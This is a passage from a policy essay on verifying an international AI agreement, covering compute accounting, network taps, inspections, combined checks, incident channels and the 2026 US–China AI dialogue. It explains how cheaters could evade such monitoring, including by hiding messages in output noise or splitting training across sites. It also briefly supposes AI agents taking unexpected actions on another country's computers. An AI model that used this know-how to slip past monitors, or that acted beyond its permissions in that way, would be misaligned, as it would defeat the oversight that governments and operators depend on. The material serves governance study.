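That calculation depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, the hidden project could make up a thirteenfold disadvantage in about two years and four months, matching what the declared projects could do when the deal began. Plan A would slow the improvement of algorithms and let data centres grow instead, because a secret project can copy a published idea but not a data centre. If governments failed to slow that improvement, the hidden project might need much less than a decade.

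### Checking what the chips do

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre records every job and shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours left for a banned training run. Suppose a centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month and its records account for 7 million. The remaining 200,000, about 3 per cent of the total, could provide about 7 × 10^23 operations. Two such months would be enough to exceed the 10^24 limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

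The owner could also falsify the records. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a way for rivals to test the records without seeing each other's secrets.

1. Simple devices called network taps record the data that travels to and from the AI servers.
2. The taps turn each record into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The inspecting country receives the hashes, and the owner keeps the records.
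3. The inspecting country later picks some hashes at random, and the owner must put the matching records into an isolated computer at the site.
4. That computer repeats the work and releases only an answer that both sides have agreed to share, such as whether the job used an approved model.

Random checks work well against large violations because these involve many separate jobs. If the inspecting country tests one job in a thousand, a cheater with 3,000 false records has a 95 per cent chance of getting caught.

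Repeating the work is useful only if the same computation gives the same result each time. AI models often seem to give slightly different results, which would let a cheater blame a mismatch on random noise or even hide messages in that noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that a checker can exactly reproduce the results of modern inference software (which runs trained models) if the checker knows certain details of how it ran. That removes one important excuse for a mismatch, but the finding does not cover training.

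Neither government would want to rely on a computer that the other had built. The inspecting country might worry that the owner's computer would give false answers, and the owner might worry that the inspector's computer would leak secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a data centre's traffic without any processor that both sides must trust. Cankaya would have devices from different suppliers compute the same hashes and compare the results. These designs could prove much more than a chip count can while revealing very little, but engineers still have to build them and let skilled attackers try to break them.

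Cankaya's design goals are for the system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install.

Forecasts of when such tools will be ready vary. Plan A allows one to two years, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose writer has recommended grants to organisations developing the tools. Scher and Thiergart think one kind of secure processor could be ready to add to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing, but they say the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the hardware checks until researchers make substantial progress. One to two years therefore looks possible for a first version, but optimistic for one that could withstand a determined superpower.

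A simpler method would limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Training across many groups requires them to exchange large updates, while answering questions mostly requires sending text. An update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second.

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could enforce such limits with small changes to existing technology and without seeing any code, though they would need physical access to the chips. But researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, which could make the limits less effective. If they made the update 100 times smaller, sending it would take only 17 minutes.

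Some agreements would also require companies to test a model before releasing it. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the released model was the one tested. Some Nvidia chips have a feature called confidential computing, which could run an approved test while keeping each side's secrets from the other. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a powerful state. They also warn that the science of testing AI is at an early stage, so a model could pass a genuine test and still be dangerous.

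### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Human inspectors could start work before most of this equipment is ready. They could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure no chips leave. Under Cankaya's proposal, guards or cameras would also watch who entered, and inspectors would sometimes check the monitoring equipment for tampering.

Inspection visits provide strong evidence about declared sites, but they also reveal more sensitive information than other methods of checking. An inspector may learn about a building's layout, power supply and security, which would help someone planning an attack. Site owners could require that inspectors come from varied backgrounds and watch each other, and that sensors send nothing except an alarm.

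Plan A deliberately accepts some of this exposure because each country is supposed to be able to destroy the other's new data centres. That might reassure a government that mainly fears its rival's AI, but it would not reassure one that mainly fears a surprise attack.

Whistleblowers and interviews need no new hardware and could reveal almost any kind of violation. But Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. If 500 people worked on a secret project and each independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 92 per cent.

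This calculation could be far too optimistic, because the Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for years even though the programme had a huge staff. A government can choose loyal staff, tell each of them very little and threaten anyone who talks. Better lie detectors might help interviewers, but governments could also use them to repress their own citizens.

Intelligence agencies can look for secret projects without the other government's consent. Spies or intercepted messages might reveal a site that no inspector knew about. But the discovery is hard to prove, because publishing the evidence could expose the source. Other countries may also doubt the claim, especially since American intelligence agencies were confident about Iraqi weapons in 2003 and turned out to be wrong.

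### Combining imperfect checks

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent kinds of check: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence gathering. Each could catch some violations that the others miss.

Suppose three checks each miss 40 per cent of violations. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss a violation is

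0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

or 6.4 per cent. But one cause could defeat them all. A government that can build a secret site and keep its staff silent may also be good at deceiving spies. Suppose 20 per cent of violations are so well hidden that every check misses them, while each check independently misses 25 per cent of the others. Each check still misses 40 per cent overall, but combining them helps much less.

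| Number of checks | Violations missed if failures are independent | Violations missed if failures are linked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 20% |

In the linked case, going from three checks to six makes almost no difference. Inspectors would gain more from checks that fail for different reasons. For example, network taps and power sensors are both useless at an undeclared site, but factory records or a defector might reveal it.

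### The hardest things to check

Counting chips may work as verification for years, but better algorithms could eventually make it useless. Astral Codex Ten warns that once a university's computers were powerful enough to train a dangerous AI, rivals who don't trust each other could no longer make a deal, because anyone could hide a few computers. Governments could keep lowering the limit on computing power, but inspectors would then have to monitor more and more ordinary research and business.

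Dispersed training causes a similar problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one large model together. A limit on the size of each data centre would not prevent this. Governments would need to limit the total number of chips outside monitored sites, and inspectors might have to visit fairly small data centres.

Military sites are hard to inspect for political as well as technical reasons. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable approaches for some agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons. Inspecting a drone's software can reveal how to defeat the drone, and an army could change the software soon after the inspection.

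Large military data centres might be easier to handle. Auditors could count the chips going in without seeing what they did, and the agreement could cap the number of chips. But every exemption would make cheating easier. If military sites had 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power and another 1.5 per cent was hidden, the declared projects in the earlier example would have only about 5.5 times as much as the military and hidden projects combined.

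Inspectors also can't prove that a country has deleted every copy of a model it has already trained. A model with a trillion parameters can fit on a portable drive, and many developers have published their models for anyone to download. Data centres can make theft harder by limiting how much data leaves the building, and inspectors can check whether licensed sites are running banned models. A cheater would need many chips to run a large model for millions of users, but a few might be enough for one cyberattack.

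Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to check for is the secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose. The model and the chips would both be legal, so inspectors would need evidence about the requests sent to the model. Collecting it would protect the agreement better but intrude more on users' privacy.

Even perfect verification won't make an agreement effective if its rules are poorly chosen. Inspectors might prove that a company stayed within the agreement's computation limit, but the resulting model could still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues therefore treat choosing effective technical rules as a separate problem.

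### What should happen after an alarm?

A monitoring system can raise an alarm when nobody has cheated, because a cosmic ray can change a bit in a computer's memory and monitoring software can make mistakes. If the system checked five million jobs a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise five false alarms every day. Treating each one as a treaty violation would soon destroy the agreement, but routinely ignoring alarms would make it easy for cheaters to dismiss real violations as errors.

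Cankaya proposes that both sides test the system to learn what its ordinary errors look like, then agree on a series of increasingly thorough investigations. The owner might first have to repeat a job, then release more records, then let inspectors examine the machine. A cheater could try to avoid proof by refusing to cooperate, but Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make such a refusal a violation in itself.

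The investigators also need to know who can decide that a violation has occurred. A critique of *AI 2040* found that Plan A lacks a procedure for deciding this, and the same gap would matter here. American and Chinese officials might disagree about what the evidence shows, as the United States and Russia disagreed about compliance with the INF Treaty after its inspections had ended.

Detection deters cheating only if it leads to consequences. If the three independent checks detect 93.6 per cent of violations but other governments respond to only a quarter of those, a cheater would face consequences for about 23 per cent of its violations. The linked checks detect only 79 per cent, but if governments responded to three-quarters of those, the cheater would face consequences for about 59 per cent. In this example, responding more often does more to deter cheating than better monitoring does.

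Governments may still hesitate to punish cheating because they might want to protect a secret source, keep trading with the cheater or avoid a confrontation that could lead to war. A range of penalties would help, from extra inspections to suspended chip deliveries to sanctions. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement carried out through the monitoring system itself, so that one government could not switch off another's chips on a false pretext.

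A violation doesn't have to end an agreement. War on the Rocks argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that rivals can reach arms-control agreements even when relations are tense. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States stayed in the treaty but said it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar was illegal and agreed to dismantle it.

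That response took six years. A similar delay might be acceptable if a hidden AI project needed more than a decade to become dangerous. It would be far too long if a country expelled the inspectors and used all its declared data centres to train a stronger model. Everyone would know on the first day, but the country's rivals could stop the training only if they had prepared a response that worked within weeks or months.

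## What can rivals do before they trust each other?

Washington and Beijing do not yet have an AI agreement that either could violate. Building one with inspectors would take years, and each government would need at least a little trust in the other before letting inspectors in. Rivals can start with steps that need less trust, because a government can take them alone or would lose little if the other side cheated.

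### Small steps without a treaty

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), a way for hostile states to begin reducing tension. One state announces a small concession, invites its rival to reciprocate, and carries out the concession on schedule whether or not the rival does. The concession should be easy for the rival to check and should leave the state able to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If it doesn't, the state makes a few more small concessions anyway, because a suspicious rival may take the first one for a trick. If the rival exploits a concession, the state retaliates just enough to restore the earlier position.

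President Kennedy did something similar on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy's gesture may not have caused these agreements, since the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous autumn. The United States had just finished a large series of tests, so it gave up little by stopping.

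### When does a step change a rival's mind?

A state that plans to exploit its rival has good reason to look friendly first. Kydd therefore argues that a signal is informative only if an untrustworthy state would lose too much by sending it.

Suppose two states choose between restraint and racing twice, with a share s of the total stakes in the first round and the rest in the second. One of them is exploitative. It values racing while its rival holds back at 5, joint restraint at 4 and a joint race at 1. Its rival will hold back in the first round, but will do so again only if the exploitative state held back too. By holding back in the first round, the exploitative state gives up (5 − 4)s. In the second round it can then exploit its rival instead of facing a joint race, which is worth an extra (5 − 1)(1 − s). It should pretend to be trustworthy whenever

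s < 4(1 − s)

which means whenever s is below 0.8. The first round would need to carry at least 80 per cent of the stakes to expose it, and no nervous government would start with that much.

A small step can still be informative if it deprives an exploitative state of something it needs. With a tenth of the stakes in the first round, such a state loses 0.1 by pretending to be trustworthy and gains 3.6. To cancel that net gain, the step would have to deprive it of a further 3.5, perhaps in weapons it was planning to use. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev promised to cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks, which a government could spare more easily if it had no plan to invade Western Europe. Kydd counts Gorbachev's concessions among the signals that persuaded the West to trust the Soviet Union.

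A step builds more trust the less likely an untrustworthy state would be to take it. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Washington is trustworthy, and a trustworthy Washington would certainly take the step. If an untrustworthy Washington would certainly take it too, Beijing's estimate should stay at 70 per cent after it sees the step. If an untrustworthy Washington would take it only half the time, the estimate should rise to 82 per cent. If it would take it only one time in ten, the estimate should rise to 96 per cent.

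Many confidence-building measures fail this test but are still worth having. Even an exploitative state usually wants to avoid an accidental war, so its willingness to install a hotline reveals little about its intentions. Rivals can still use the hotline to correct a mistake before anyone acts on it.

### A teleprinter and some rules for sailors

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The two governments agreed on a hotline in June 1963, and it was working by 30 August. It carried typed messages rather than voices, which gave translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, so each side would soon notice if the other stopped answering.

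The line proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, an American carrier launched aircraft to help. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why. Soviet commanders could otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, captains had to keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres and stop aiming their guns at each other's ships to simulate attacks. Naval officers from both countries met every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

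The agreement did not limit the number of ships, and it needed no inspectors because each crew could see what the other was doing. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. The rules worked well against accidents but could not prevent a collision that a government wanted. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

### Calls that China did not answer

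The United States and China have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008, but China has often left such lines unanswered in crises. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach a senior official. China suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

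Better equipment would not have helped, because Chinese officers can seldom speak for their government until Communist Party leaders have settled on a position. Some Chinese strategists also think that a reliable crisis line would make the United States feel safe enough to send more ships and aircraft close to China. They see answering the telephone as a concession and refusing to answer as a way to punish Washington.

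A channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way. It would be more likely to work if engineers or civilian officials could exchange routine facts without waiting for their leaders to decide what an incident meant.

### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

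In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even a government that hoped to dominate the world would want its own leaders to control its nuclear weapons, so the promise reveals little about either side's intentions. It included no way to check compliance, and it still allowed AI to analyse warnings of an attack, which could mislead the humans who make the decision. But it gave later negotiators wording that both governments had already accepted.

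Trump and Xi agreed to new government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Diplomats and science officials had handled the Geneva talks, but by then trade negotiators were coordinating most AI issues, according to Fudan University. The negotiators already met often, which made them a more dependable channel. Fudan expected their role to shift the talks towards trade matters such as export controls.

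The two governments described the purpose of their AI dialogue differently from the start. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson talks about developing AI, governing it better and serving the common welfare of the world. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted something narrower, a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from hostile non-state groups. Bessent also said Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead.

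A shared fear of terrorists is a sensible place to begin, since neither government has to trust the other's military plans to act on it. But if Bessent is right about why China agreed to talk, China may lose interest as it catches up.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

Chinese and US officials held their first AI session during trade talks in the United States, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of the visit, the two governments published separate accounts of what the leaders had agreed. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) summarises the White House's account, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the main points of the Chinese one.

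| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Uses "artificial intelligence" |

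The two versions agree on the substance, which is encouraging. The difference in terms may be harmless, because the US government now uses "super intelligence" so broadly. But someone who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary AI agent could claim that the channel did not cover it under the term's narrower meaning.

Xi also told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to China's summary of their talks (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

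ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to sign a separate memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them. The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel, because military commanders might have to judge whether an intrusion by an AI agent was the start of an attack. China's one-page statement gave few details.

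### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. In a speech nine days earlier, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

The two presidents disagreed in public. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump did acknowledge that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. The Chinese foreign ministry's account says Trump also called for cooperation but describes no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges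 U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The most specific promise came from Bessent in a television interview the next day, covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These are very different rules, because a drone that chose its own target would break the first but might not break the second, depending on what counts as major.

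Either rule would go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the main evidence for the agreement is one American official's description of it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the promise would work. A general who has decided to launch a major attack will normally want to order it personally, so the narrower rule would constrain an aggressive state very little. The broader rule would constrain it much more, but an inspector could hardly check compliance, because the same drone can work with or without a human's approval.

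Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Washington also tightened its chip controls that week. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that American policy had changed little.

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen and issued a joint "Declaration toward Peace". *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) lists its four subjects as nuclear risks, fuel supplies, UN reform and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The three powers promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

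The declaration repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first said this together in 1985. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated it in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and made nuclear threats. Signing such a statement is therefore a poor signal of a government's intentions.

### Did the November session take place?

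It is unclear whether officials held the AI session that both governments had promised for November. When a reporter asked in October about the date and the rank of the officials, China's foreign ministry referred the question to the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments had not announced a date by 17 November. A week later, Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), still described the session as due that month.

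The governments could count the Shenzhen meeting as the November exchange, since Bessent had linked it to the dialogue. But the presidents had only about an hour and also had to discuss trade, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, so they could not have settled the technical details.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting is about trade: completing tariff cuts on some $30 billion of each other's goods and deciding what to do about a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If trade negotiators still run the AI talks, they will have to divide their time between AI and tariffs.

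### What an incident channel needs

An article from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives some indication of what Chinese officials wanted from the November session. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss at November's AI dialogue?"), a person involved in the Chinese negotiations says that time was very short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The article argues that they should agree on what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also calls for consequences for a government that fails to report.

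A reporting threshold is hard to choose. Suppose American companies record 400 unexpected actions by their AI agents in a year, and four of them affect Chinese computers. If Washington reports all 400, 99 per cent of its messages will be irrelevant to Beijing, and Chinese officials may stop reading them carefully. If it waits until it has confirmed that a Chinese system was affected, every message will be relevant, but China may have found the agent first. The governments could send a short warning as soon as they suspect an agent has entered the other country's systems, and follow it with a full report within a few days.

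The threshold also has to apply to companies, because a government can't warn its rival about something it doesn't know about. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told Australia about a month after recording the breach. Each government would therefore need a domestic rule requiring companies to report at least as quickly as the channel requires.

The channel would need staff on duty at all hours who understood AI systems and had permission to reply. They would also need a procedure. For example, the receiving country could acknowledge a warning within an hour, preserve its computer records and ask a fixed set of technical questions. The sending country could stop the agent and provide the internet addresses it had used. Both governments could delay any retaliation for an agreed period unless the damage was continuing.

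False alarms could come from faulty monitoring or from someone using AI to imitate an official. Codes that prove who sent a message would help against impostors, and regular test messages would show that the line works. The governments should also make clear that a warning is not a confession, or officials will hesitate to send one. A state could abuse this protection by reporting a deliberate break-in as an accident, so a warning should count for more if it arrives before the victim notices the break-in.

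| What the channel needs | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | It is for "serious" incidents, which they have not defined |
| Staff | Nothing |
| Reply procedure | Bessent expects prompt warnings, but the governments have not explained what should follow one |
| Protection against false alarms | No published details |

The governments may have agreed on more in private. Secrecy is reasonable for security codes and telephone numbers, but less so for the threshold, which companies need to know. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack if the two sides lack shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond.

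Even a good channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Abiri thinks the next talks should cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's interest in testing before release suggests Washington might discuss this, though China's summary of the September agreement did not list it.

### Scientists and the United Nations

Experts can discuss such questions before their governments are ready to. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

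American and Soviet scientists began holding similar unofficial meetings, the Pugwash conferences, in 1957, and their discussions of how to detect nuclear tests helped prepare the way for arms control. But scientists cannot commit a government or a company. The red line on self-improvement has had little visible effect on Chinese and American developers, who are now working on AI that helps build better AI. The meetings are most useful for finding out which words the two sides understand differently and for training people whom officials can call on later.

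A more modest version might suit governments too. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust might hinder even that.

The UN gives other countries a forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. The panel can assess evidence but cannot make rules. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, with its Washington talks as a supplement, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members, and Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that it still does not favor global rules.

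The UN bodies can still help countries that would otherwise learn of American and Chinese decisions only after they were made. The panel could publish a definition of a serious AI incident, which Washington and Beijing could use without appearing to accept each other's wording. But the ban on military subjects excludes the incidents most likely to start a war, so the two powers would have to handle those themselves.

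### Anthropic's six-week delay

A company can also take a first step alone. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also hold back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

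This resembles Osgood's method because Anthropic acted first without requiring anything from its competitors. But it is a weak signal to Beijing, because a company that wanted to win the race while looking responsible could do the same. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

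Chinese officials also can't see whether a training run has started. If Anthropic releases nothing, they can't tell whether it has slowed down or is keeping its best model for itself. Anthropic does not speak for the US government, which disagrees with it about the need for limits. The company has argued for chip controls that would preserve a long American lead, so Beijing may read the delay as a sign that Anthropic thinks it is comfortably ahead.

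The delay would be more informative if outside inspectors confirmed it and if it lasted long enough for Anthropic to lose part of its lead. It may matter more to American competitors, who can match it without waiting for a treaty. If OpenAI and Google did so, Washington could offer to make the pause mandatory in exchange for a similar rule in China.

### Do talks replace action?

Talks can make governments look busy while AI companies race ahead. Biden and Xi agreed to discuss AI in November 2023. Three years later, their governments had held two known rounds of official talks and had not published a definition of an incident. A president can present each summit as progress, and a company can oppose national rules by arguing that international ones are coming. The warmth in Shenzhen may have made the problem worse, since Bessent called an unexplained promise about military AI one of the trip's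 major achievements. After the May summit, DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* had already described the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

Sheehan's plan for safety in parallel relies on the argument that rivals should start small because the alternative may be doing nothing at all. Small arrangements can also make larger ones easier. American and Soviet officers learned to work together on naval incidents and missile inspections, and later agreements relied on that experience. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts looked like an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' friendship.

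Both arguments can be right, and deadlines help show which one fits. The hotline of 1963 started working 71 days after the two governments signed the agreement. By 5 December 2026 the AI incident channel was 70 days old, and in November Bessent was still saying that the two sides were establishing it. A teleprinter was simpler to agree on because nobody had to define an AI incident first, but a test message between two named offices needs no such definition either. If Washington and Beijing cannot exchange one by the spring, they are unlikely to manage inspections.

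Even a working line between the two governments would reveal little about whether either would hold back. To show that it would, a government could take a step that would set it back if it were planning to race. For example, it could let the other side's inspectors monitor its largest data centre for a few months, with equipment that recorded only whether the chips were training a large new model. If the government needed the building for a secret race, it would lose months of work. Otherwise, it would lose some privacy, and it could end the monitoring if its rival offered nothing in return.
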